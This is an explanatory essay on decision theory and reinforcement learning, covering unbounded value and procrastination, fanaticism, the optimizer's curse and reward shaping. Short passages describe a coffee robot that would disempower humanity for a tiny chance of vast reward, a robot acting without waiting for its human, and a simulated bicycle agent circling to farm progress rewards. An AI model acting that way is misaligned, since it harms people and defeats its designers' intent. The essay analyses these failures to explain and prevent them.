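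The bound still holds for any one plan. A sound bottle in year 100 is worth 13,781, and the reason to keep it until then weighs only 82. But Nadia's end is to drink the wine when it is as good as possible, and that end has no greatest value, so the bound doesn't limit her reason to keep the bottle. For any given weight, there is a later year for which the reason to keep the bottle until then weighs more.

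Attenuation doesn't set a limit either. Each year of waiting reduces the chance of a sound bottle, but the wine's value grows faster than the chance shrinks, so the reason to wait eventually outweighs competing reasons. Suppose Nadia has promised to open the bottle at her daughter's wedding today, and the promise has a weight of 1,000. Waiting until year 160 has an expected value of about 1,140, even though the bottle has only about a 0.03 per cent chance of lasting that long.

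The coffee robot that valued disempowering humanity at −1,000,000 faces the same problem if it values every additional cup equally. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10^16 cups has an expected value of 10 million, which outweighs the harm. This is Thorstad's rapid swamping again, but with only a tiny chance of success.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use a similar case to ask whether anyone should follow such reasoning. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person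 dies that night.

Anyone who thinks making all the trades was a mistake has to say where the mistake began. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, in some cases, no increase in the payoff can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. They call a theory reckless if it always ranks an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough payoff above a sure thing. If a theory isn't timid, at every stage some larger payoff makes the next trade an improvement, and a long enough series of improvements brings the probability as close to zero as we like. The theory must then be reckless, unless it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

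For anyone who follows expected value, being reckless amounts to having no upper limit on value. Such a person prefers a gamble that succeeds with probability p only if its prize is worth more than 1/p times the sure thing. When value has no upper limit, a prize that large is always possible, however small p is.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends Fanaticism, a principle close to recklessness. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research with a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100 and the bednets would save a billion people. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also considers the reverse case, in which people make significant sacrifices to lower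 the chance of extreme disaster very slightly.

Most people find the donor's case absurd, and Wilkinson admits that it conflicts with his own intuition. He replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a donor could understand exactly how small 1 in 10^100 is and still buy the bednets.

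Wilkinson has better arguments about what rejecting Fanaticism would involve. One way to reject it is to ignore very small chances, as Bradley Monton and others propose. If Nadia ignored chances below 1 in 1,000, her best plan would be to drink in year 134, with an expected value of about 364. A plan to drink in year 135 would count as worthless, although the bottle is only slightly less likely to survive until then. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper describes a more general difficulty for people who reject Fanaticism but want to rank gambles the same way when all the payoffs are scaled up or down. They must sometimes prefer a minuscule payoff to a vast one because the minuscule one is almost imperceptibly more likely.

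Putting an upper limit on total value leads to a different problem, which Wilkinson develops from an objection of Derek Parfit's. Suppose each of the first ten happy lives adds 1 to the value of the world, and any further ones add nothing. A donor can bring about one happy life for certain, or take an even chance of bringing about four. If nobody else has ever had a happy life, the gamble is better, with an expected value of 2 rather than 1. If nine ancient Egyptians had happy lives, only one more can count, so the certain option is better, with a value of 1 rather than an expected 0.5. The donor would have to study Egyptology to know where to send her money, although nothing she does can affect the Egyptians.

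Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. They also object that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one. A reckless trustee would have to abandon a plan that was certain to save a million people if some other plan had any chance of saving infinitely many. So the argument against setting limits is strong, but it doesn't show that we should follow expected value in every case.

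### Ways to stop waiting

Nadia could commit to a date, for example by giving the bottle to a friend with firm instructions to open it in year 99. The wine whose quality in year n is n/(n+1) will then have a quality of 0.99.

Arntzenius and colleagues explain the value of such commitments with another puzzle. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can eat any finite number of them without penalty, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, and she cares most about staying. Whatever other pieces she eats, she does better to eat the next one too, because one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. If she can bind herself in advance, she can eat a million pieces and stop. If she can't, and her choice about each piece doesn't influence her later choices, they hold that rationality requires her to eat every piece. They conclude that God would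 be punishing her for lacking the power to bind herself, not for being irrational.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects Arntzenius and colleagues' claim that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. He argues that the claim would have surprising implications for other debates about how to make decisions. One could say instead that Eve's whole sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this verdict couldn't motivate her, because she only ever faces one decision at a time.

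Committing to a year has two drawbacks. The commitment has to be binding, because when year 99 arrives Nadia will again see a gain in waiting one more year. The date is also arbitrary, since a later one would always have been better. The arbitrariness hardly matters if the wine's value is capped at 1, because she loses less than 0.01 by choosing year 99. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest a similar rule for someone God allows to choose any finite lifespan, who should pick a very large number of years if the value of a longer life approaches a limit. If the value has no limit, they think we can only rank the choices, with two years better than one and three better than two.

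Nadia could manage without a fixed date by leaving the decision to chance. If she rolled a hundred-sided die each year and opened the bottle when it came up 1, she would be certain to drink the wine eventually, and its quality would average about 0.95. Chance would work against Eve, because she has to hold out for ever, while Nadia needs to stop waiting only once. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that if Eve had even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

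Capping the value of the wine also gives Nadia a date, as long as the wine reaches the cap or might spoil on the way. But the date depends on the cap. Raising the cap from ten times today's quality to 100 times moves the best year from 24 to 48. A cap also makes her timid. If her bottle has reached the cap, she would refuse to exchange it for one a million times better that carried a 0.1 per cent greater risk of being spoiled. That may be reasonable for wine, but it is much less reasonable for the charitable trust, because the thousandth person it saves has as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical about limits on how bad things can get, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

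The remaining option is a fixed horizon. If the founder requires the trust to spend everything within 50 years, the trustees can wait until year 50, knowing that they will then stop. Death sets a horizon for most people who own wine, which is probably why the puzzle doesn't trouble them. But a horizon can greatly reduce expected value. With 10 per cent growth and a 5 per cent risk of spoiling, Nadia's expected value is about 9 with a limit of 50 years, compared with 82 if she plans for year 100. And someone who ignored everything after the horizon would have no reason to avoid causing a disaster the year after it.

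### Agents that trust their successors

An agent can also put off acting forever when it gains nothing by waiting. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything as it is, including its own code. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have found a sound argument that someone will press it later. Either way, someone will press the button, so it doesn't need to press it now. The agent reasons the same way at every step, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

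The agent is wrong about the baseline. Suppose a press is worth 1. The agent is certain that the button will be pressed whether or not it acts now, so it gives its reason to act an estimated weight of 0. In fact the button will not be pressed unless it acts, so the true weight is 1, the most the bound allows. In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant traces the error to a missing base case. Each agent's confidence depends on the next agent, but the chain never reaches one that presses the button.

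Fallenstein and Soares study agents that change their own code only when they can prove that the change is safe. If such an agent and its successor use the same logical theory, the agent can't safely assume that whatever its successor proves is true. The theory would then include the assumption that whatever it proves is true, and Löb's theorem implies that such a theory can prove anything. Without that assumption, the agent can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself, but it does press the button, because it can't prove that its successor will.

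Giving each successor a different theory doesn't automatically help. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories, each of which extends ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound. Such theories can be true only of nonstandard number systems, which contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. In such a system, it can be true that someone presses the button at some step even if that step is one of the extra numbers, which no agent could reach.

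One partial solution is for each successor to use a slightly weaker theory, but an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven changes to itself. Another is for agents to trust their successors only about claims that a computer could check one step at a time, such as the claim that a disaster never happens. The claim that someone will eventually press the button can't be checked this way, because no finite number of steps without a press would refute it. Fallenstein and Soares show that agents with this limited trust can justify any number of changes to themselves if they discount later rewards. Discounting also gives the agent a reason not to delay. If a press lost 1 per cent of its value with each step, the agent would gain 0.01 by pressing the button now instead of at the next step.

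But discounting implies that what happens late enough hardly matters. In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant thought agents might need to value outcomes this way, but wondered whether a wonderful civilisation that ended after a finite time could ever be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely.

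## Choosing the best-looking of ten plans

Most of the agents so far have known the exact probabilities. Real agents must estimate how much a plan would help, and their estimates contain errors. If an agent has coherent probabilities and values a plan by multiplying the value of its end by the estimated rise in probability, those errors can't make the plan's estimated value exceed the end's, because even a badly wrong probability can't exceed 1.

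Many agents score plans without calculating any probabilities. Suppose an island clinic needs a crate of vaccine, and delivering it in time is worth 1. A planning program scores each route by starting from a standard figure and adding or subtracting points for the weather, the distance and the carrier's record. Since the crate can't arrive unless someone sends it, the score should equal the route's chance of success. But the total can exceed 1, and a route with many advantages might score 1.3. On that score, the reason to use the route outweighs the delivery it is for. The reason's actual weight is still at most 1, so only its estimated weight exceeds the value of the delivery.

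### The optimizer's curse

The program's scores are unbiased if their high and low errors cancel out, so that many scores of the same route would average its true value. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, as Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A route can score highest because it is good or because its error happened to be large and positive, so picking the top route favours positive errors.

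*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best. Because that option's estimate is unbiased, it equals the option's true value on average. So the highest estimate averages at least the true value of the best option, and the chosen option can't be worth more than that.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. This average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options.

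A commenter on that post objected that equal options are a corner case, and asked whether the post's method of correcting estimates would help at all in a typical case. Another commenter added that the curse matters less the more the true values vary. Smith and Winkler call equal options the worst case in one sense, because even perfect estimates couldn't separate them. They also tried three options with evenly spaced true values. Their original figures for these were too low, which made the curse seem to shrink quickly as the options moved apart. Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed out the mistake, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) traces it to the simulation and gives larger figures. The gaps and overestimates below are in standard deviations of the error.

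| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Overestimate as first published | Overestimate as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of one standard deviation, the agent picks the best option almost three times in four but still expects about half a standard deviation too much. The curse matters less as the options move apart, but it becomes negligible only when they are far apart.

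*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, says that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. If every estimate is equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. Choices get worse when some estimates are much noisier than others.

### Ten routes and a ferry

Suppose a ferry could take the vaccine straight to the island. According to years of records, it arrives in time on 80 per cent of crossings, so its score is 0.8, with no error. The program also considers ten indirect routes, which combine flights, lorries and fishing boats. Each has a true chance of success of 0.5, but its score has an independent bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The program picks the option with the highest score.

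A single indirect route would score above 0.8 about 27 per cent of the time, but with ten such routes, at least one almost always would.

| Indirect routes considered | Average score of the best-looking one | Chance of wrongly rejecting the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 47% |
| 4 | 1.01 | 72% |
| 10 | 1.27 | 96% |
| 30 | 1.52 | over 99.9% |

Once there are four routes, the best-looking one scores higher on average than the delivery is worth. Searching more widely makes the result worse, because the program finds more errors and no better routes. With ten routes, the program 96 per cent of the time gives up a 0.8 chance of delivery for a 0.5 chance. Such inflated scores would also make the robot in the off-switch game more likely to act without waiting for its human.

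These figures are correct only if the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share inputs, as when several plans for developing an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil there is. Shared errors weaken the curse because they raise or lower all the scores together. If all ten routes had the same error, the highest score would average 0.5, and the program would wrongly reject the ferry 27 per cent of the time, as it would with a single route.

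Since scores above 1 are impossible, the program's designers might replace every such score with 1. The average score of the best-looking route would then fall from 1.27 to about 0.98, which is still almost twice its true value. But the program would reject the ferry exactly as often as before, because a score lowered to 1 still beats the ferry's 0.8. The cap might change which indirect route the program picks, but those routes are all equally poor.

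A cap does help if the ferry is certain to arrive in time. Without one, some indirect route would score above 1 about 82 per cent of the time, and the program would trade a certain delivery for an even chance of one. With the cap, no route can score higher than the ferry, so the program makes no mistakes as long as it settles ties in the ferry's favour. A cap therefore stops an agent from giving up a certain end for a means to it, but not from giving up a good chance of the end for a much worse one.

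### Pulling estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as evidence and combining it with a prior, which is a view of the option's likely value formed before seeing the estimate. Suppose the designers know from other deliveries that indirect routes succeed about half the time, and that their chances vary from route to route with a standard deviation of 0.25. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves, Bayes' theorem gives:

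share kept = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

adjusted score = prior mean + share kept × (score − prior mean)

Each route keeps 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25), or a fifth, of its surplus over 0.5. A route that scored 1.27 now scores about 0.65, which is below the ferry. To beat the ferry, a route would need an original score above 2, which is three standard errors above its true value. The chance that any of the ten scores that high is about 1.3 per cent.

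The ferry keeps its 0.8 because its score has no error. Shrinking works where capping failed because it reduces the noisy scores and leaves the reliable one unchanged. If every score were equally noisy and had the same prior, shrinking would preserve their order.

A commenter on the LessWrong post made the same point with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box was correctly labelled 50. The labels on the other nine could be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest was 60. All nine held 45 coins, so the box labelled 60 was a worse choice than the first. The reader could have suspected this from the labels, since the nine unreliable ones averaged only about 48.6.

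Another commenter complained that adjusting the estimates only produces new ones, which have the same problem when the agent picks the highest. The program's original scores are unbiased in the sense that they are right on average for a route with a given true value. But the program doesn't know the true values when it chooses, so it needs estimates that are right on average for a given set of scores. Thaler (1988) draws a similar distinction to explain the winner's curse at auctions. A bidder has to distinguish an object's expected value given what she knew beforehand from its expected value given that she has won, because winning is a sign that she may have overestimated it.

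If the prior is correct, picking the highest adjusted score therefore causes no further disappointment on average. If the routes varied as the prior implies, the highest adjusted score would average 0.67, and so would the true chance of the route with that score. In the clinic's case, every route is worth 0.5, but the highest adjusted score averages 0.65 because the prior allows for differences that don't exist. The adjustment reduces the overestimate from 0.77 to 0.15.

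The bell-curve prior has a small fault, since it gives each route about a 2 per cent chance of being worth more than 1. A prior limited to values between 0 and 1 would fix this and keep every estimate within that range, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. No noisy route could then score as high as a certain ferry, and the program would need neither a cap nor a rule about ties.

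### When the prior is wrong

Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities in this remedy should come from, and a commenter on the LessWrong post also found it unclear which prior to use. The ferry example shows how much the choice of prior matters. In the table, only the prior's mean changes, while its standard deviation stays at 0.25.

| Prior mean for indirect routes | Chance of wrongly rejecting the ferry |
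|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 57% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

A correction can improve the estimate but make the choice worse. Adjusting with a prior mean of 0.9 leads to more wrong choices than not adjusting, yet the highest adjusted score averages 0.97, which is within the bound and closer to the truth than 1.27. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on selecting treatments using randomized experiments, likewise concludes that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate value or the right choice.

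A prior can also be too pessimistic. Suppose one of the indirect routes really has a 0.95 chance of success. With a prior mean of 0.5, that route still needs an original score above 2 to beat the ferry, and its chance of getting one is less than 2 per cent.

One reply is to learn the prior from the estimates. Statisticians do this with hierarchical models, which treat the options as a group and use all of them to judge how much they differ. The ten routes' scores will usually be about as spread out as random error alone would make them, which suggests that the routes hardly differ. If the program therefore gave every route the average of the ten scores, it would wrongly reject the ferry only about 3 per cent of the time. The method works only when there are several comparable options, and it would hide one excellent route among nine ordinary ones.

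Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, try to make the adjustment depend less on the prior. They work at Meta on online experiments, where the same data may serve both to select a treatment and to measure its effect. Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor in addition to one shared by all the experiments. In simulations for the paper's 2026 version, ordinary shrinkage did best when the prior was right, but it pulled estimates down too far when the true effects were larger than the prior assumed. The hybrid method did better than no adjustment at every prior mean they tried. So a mediocre prior may still be better than none, although the ferry example shows that a bad enough prior can do harm under ordinary shrinkage.

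Better evidence makes the prior less important. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested examining the most promising options hardest, as if trying to prove that they aren't so good. Suppose the program makes a fresh estimate of the best-looking route and relies on that alone. If the new estimate is as noisy as the old one, the program wrongly rejects the ferry about 26 per cent of the time instead of 96 per cent. If the standard error is 0.1, the error rate falls to about 0.1 per cent. With the original prior and a standard error of 0.1, a route would keep 86 per cent of its surplus instead of 20 per cent. The excellent route would then beat the ferry about 85 per cent of the time if the program examined it.

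The second estimate has to be independent of the first, because checking a plan against the model used to select it repeats the same errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines the use of one fitted model both to choose a policy and to predict how well it will do. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, no policy has any real benefit, but the model still predicts a gain from the chosen policy.

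The economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey correct the winner's estimate in another way. According to SciTechDaily, their corrected estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, even for an option picked because it looked best. This would give the clinic a fairer idea of what to expect from the chosen route.

Ben-Haim's own proposal does without a prior. The agent decides what result it would accept and then picks the plan whose estimate could be furthest wrong without the result falling below that level:

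robustness = (estimate − acceptable level) / size of a typical error

If the clinic would accept a 0.7 chance, an indirect route that scores 1.27 has a robustness of (1.27 − 0.7) / 0.5, or about 1.1. The ferry's robustness has no limit, because its score is above 0.7 and contains no error, so the program chooses the ferry. But if the clinic insists on a 0.9 chance, the ferry is certain to fall short and has a robustness of 0. The indirect route's robustness is still about 0.7, so the program chooses that route. With this method, the clinic has to decide what chance is good enough instead of guessing about the routes, and if it sets an unrealistic requirement, the program repeats the original mistake.

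### Ten legs at 0.9

An indirect route may have many steps, and errors in estimating each step's chance of success compound. If a route has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a true chance of 0.9, the route has a 35 per cent chance of success. A program that estimates each step's chance at 0.95 would calculate 60 per cent. With twenty steps, the true chance is 12 per cent and the program's estimate is 36 per cent, about three times too high.

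These errors can't push a weight past the bound, but they do make it shrink less than it should. The ten-leg route should keep 35 per cent of the delivery's weight but keeps 60 per cent, so the program may prefer it to a direct option that has a 0.5 chance of success and keeps 50 per cent.

Random errors about the legs wouldn't have this effect by themselves. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the product of the estimates is also right on average. But a planner who chooses a carrier for each leg will favour carriers whose chances are overestimated. Suppose every carrier has a 0.9 chance of completing its leg, and its estimate is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95. With two carriers to choose from on each of ten legs, the higher estimate averages 0.925, and the estimated chance of delivery averages 46 per cent. With ten carriers on each leg, at least one will almost always have an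 estimate of 0.95, so the estimated chance of delivery is about 60 per cent, although the true chance is still 35 per cent.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* describes the general pattern with a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events. At each choice, an analyst picks the option with the higher estimated payoff, then averages those payoffs to value the whole tree. This systematically overestimates the tree's value. The post's author and two colleagues, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, proposed correcting the bias with either hierarchical models or the parametric bootstrap, which estimates the size of the bias using data simulated from a fitted model.

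### How people judge chains

People tend to overestimate the probability that every event in a chain will happen, even when they know the exact chance of each one. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes the bets. One was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was to draw a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90 per cent were red. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.48 and the first bet's is 0.50.

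People made the opposite mistake about a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10 per cent were red. This bet has a 0.52 chance of winning, but they preferred the simple bet at 0.50. Tversky and Kahneman attribute both mistakes to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single draw, 0.9 or 0.1, and don't adjust it enough.

They infer that people will be too optimistic about plans in which many steps must all succeed, such as developing a new product, and will underestimate the risk that a system with many essential parts will fail. The same bias should make people overvalue the ten-leg route and undervalue backups. If the clinic could send ten crates independently, each with a 0.1 chance of arriving in time, the chance that at least one arrived would be 65 per cent, but someone anchored on 0.1 would expect much less.

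The differences between these bets are small, so the choices show the direction of the bias but not its size. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured the size in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. They had 29 students learn the proportions of marbles in five boxes by watching samples, and then estimate the chances of single draws and of particular pairs of draws. The students overestimated the chances of single draws by only 0.03 to 0.04 on average, but those of pairs by 0.17 to 0.18. In about half of their estimates, they rated a pair as more likely than one of the draws in it, which is impossible. Watching more samples made them better at ranking the pairs but didn't reduce the overestimation.

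Most of the students whose answers were consistent enough to analyse seemed to average the two chances instead of multiplying them. Nilsson and colleagues modelled this by giving the lower chance a weight of 0.8 and the higher one 0.2. For draws with chances of 0.5 and 0.8, the correct answer is 0.40, but the model gives 0.56. If people averaged longer chains in the same way, a route whose legs each had a 0.9 chance of success would seem to have a 0.9 chance overall, whether it had two legs or ten. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested only pairs.

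Researchers disagree about the cause. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, propose that people reason in line with probability theory but with random noise. They have to explain why people rate a combination as likelier than one of its parts at least 80 per cent of the time for some events and very rarely for others. Nilsson and colleagues found evidence against an earlier version of the noise theory, since students whose estimates varied more didn't make this mistake more often. There may be no single explanation. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another, and her results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations.

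In a second experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, some students could see their own estimates for the single draws while they judged the pairs. They overestimated the pairs by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for students who had to rely on memory. Even among those who could see their estimates, only about half seemed to multiply them.

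## A bicycle that rides in circles: rewards for intermediate steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and it learns to act so as to maximize its total reward. Because most of the reward usually lies in the future, the agent also learns a value for each action in each state, or situation. This value is its estimate of the total reward to come if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, an earlier action is a means to that goal, and its value is an estimate of its weight as a means, measured from a baseline of zero.

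An agent that gets a reward only at the goal can take a very long time to learn, since at first it has to reach the goal by luck. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, which is called shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

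### How circling pays

Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1, each step towards it earns 0.1, and there is no penalty for steps away. If the bicycle takes one step away and one step back, it earns 0.1 and is where it started. Eleven of these loops earn 1.1, more than the goal is worth. If the goal is five steps away, riding straight there earns 1.5, including the rewards for progress. Sixteen loops earn more than that, and the bicycle can keep circling indefinitely.

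Discounting later rewards makes riding straight to the goal worth more than circling only if the discount is steep. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, circling forever is worth about 5 and the direct ride about 1.45. With a factor of 0.9, circling is worth about 0.5 and the direct ride about 1.1.

Riding in a loop doesn't make the bicycle more likely to reach the goal, so the loop has no weight as a means to the goal. Each reward of 0.1 is well within the bound, but the total exceeds it because the bicycle can receive the same reward repeatedly. Kenny's reason to buy flour exceeded the bound in a similar way when the value of the display was counted twice.

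The agent itself makes no mistake about its rewards. Its designers meant the 0.1 as payment for a means, but the agent's total includes it on the same terms as the reward for the goal. (Whether agents can come to want a means for itself is a question for the next section.)

Penalizing time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Klassen's example, every step carries a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then earn 3 − 2 = 1, so a bicycle with enough time still scores higher by circling than by reaching the goal. A bonus below 2 would make this loop lose points, but in a more complicated task the designers would have to check every possible loop.

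### Taking the payment back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designers give every state a number Φ, called its potential, and add this reward to each step:

added reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here γ is the discount factor. Whatever potentials the designers choose, a policy is best with the added rewards if and only if it is best without them.

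Suppose each state's potential is −0.1 times its distance from the goal in steps, and γ is 1. A bicycle five steps away has a potential of −0.5. Moving a step further away lowers the potential to −0.6 and gives a reward of −0.1. Moving back gives a reward of 0.1, so the rewards for the loop add up to zero. On a longer ride, each intermediate state's potential is added when the bicycle arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the first and last potentials remain, so the bicycle gets a total of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 for reaching the goal, however many loops it makes on the way.

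*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes this as a guarantee that no cycle yields a net benefit. That isn't quite true when the discount factor γ is below 1 and potentials are negative. With γ = 0.99, the loop earns about 0.01. But all the loops of an endless ride add up to 0.5, the same as the added rewards for riding straight to the goal, so circling still has no advantage.

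The proof starts with the equation for an action's value, which is its expected reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state. Subtracting the present state's potential from both sides and rearranging gives an equation of the same form for the task with the added rewards. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Klassen notes that this reduction is the same for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

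The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. If γ is 1, it also assumes that the agent is certain to reach a final state whatever it does, and that it then stays there and earns nothing more. A bicycle that could circle forever doesn't meet this condition, but one with some chance of falling at every step would, if a fall ended the ride.

The final state must also have a potential of 0, however the ride ends. Suppose a fall ends the ride, but the final state keeps the potential of the place where the bicycle fell. A bicycle that falls one step from the goal then gets 0.4 in added rewards, and one that falls at the start gets none, so the shaping favors falling near the goal. If the potential is 0 after any fall, both bicycles get 0.5, and the shaping doesn't change which ride is better.

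Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary unless the designers know more about the task. Any other change, apart from rescaling the original rewards, could make a worse policy look best in some task.

### Potentials and the bound

Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state is its true value, because learning would then be easy. If the goal is worth 1 and γ is 1, this value is the chance of reaching the goal from that state when the agent acts as well as possible. The added reward for a step before the end is then:

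1 × (chance of the goal after the step − chance before it)

This is the formula for the weight of a means, with the present chance as the baseline. A step that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 adds a reward of 0.4. If the next step reaches the goal, its reward is 1 for the goal minus 0.9, which leaves 0.1. The added reward is therefore part of the goal's reward, given early. If the bicycle falls instead, the 0.9 is subtracted and there is no other reward.

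The theorem doesn't require potentials to be this sensible. If the designers gave a lamp post a potential of 1,000, riding up to it could add about 1,000 in reward, far more than the goal is worth. Riding away would lose about as much, so the best policy would be the same as before. Potential-based shaping therefore prevents the added rewards from making a useless detour better than reaching the goal, even though a single reward can exceed the bound.

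It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy quickly. Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's starting estimates. If one agent gets the added rewards and another instead starts with estimates raised by each state's potential, both change their estimates by the same amounts after the same experiences. With almost all the usual ways of choosing actions, they are also equally likely to choose any given action next. The lamp post's potential therefore has the same effect as raising the starting estimate for being there by 1,000, which the agent may need a long time to correct. Starting estimates that are too low can be even worse, because the time needed to find a goal may then grow exponentially with the size of the task.

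### Values that rise with distance from the goal

An agent can also overvalue the steps to a goal when the goal gives the only reward. Q-learning, a widely used method, updates the value of an action by moving it towards this target:

target = reward received + γ × highest estimated value in the next state

The agent can thus learn about early steps from its estimates of later ones. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. This is the optimizer's curse, which led the clinic to reject the ferry. The clinic's program chose a route once, while Q-learning takes a maximum at every update and uses the inflated result to estimate earlier steps.

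Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the error. Suppose n actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error, spread evenly between −ε and +ε. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of:

ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions and errors of up to 0.1 either way, this is about 0.067. The table shows how the error builds up in their worst case, where every update adds the full amount. The goal is worth 1, and an agent zero further steps away reaches it with its next action.

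| Further steps to the goal | True value, γ = 0.95 | Learned value, γ = 0.95 | True value, γ = 0.9 | Learned value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.17 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.005 | 0.60 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the learned values exceed the value of the goal and rise with distance from it, so the agent has no reason to approach. With a factor of 0.9, the values are still much too high, but they stay below the goal's value of 1 and fall with distance, so they guide the agent toward the goal. In this model, the values exceed the goal's value exactly when they rise with distance, which happens at discount factors above about 0.94.

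Thrun and Schwartz tested their analysis on a simulated robot that had five possible movements, earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for hitting an obstacle. With their most successful learning method, the robot failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With a less successful method, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed the final reward of 1. They also calculated that learning a 60-step route with five actions at each step requires errors to stay below about 0.0094.

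Random rewards can have the same effect. In an experiment in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning*, an agent could make any of 170 roulette bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every one-dollar bet lost about 5 cents on average, so the best choice was to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning's estimates of each bet's value were between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule for adjusting the estimates reduced this to about $9.60. The estimates are certain to reach the true values eventually, but 100,000 rounds were far too few.

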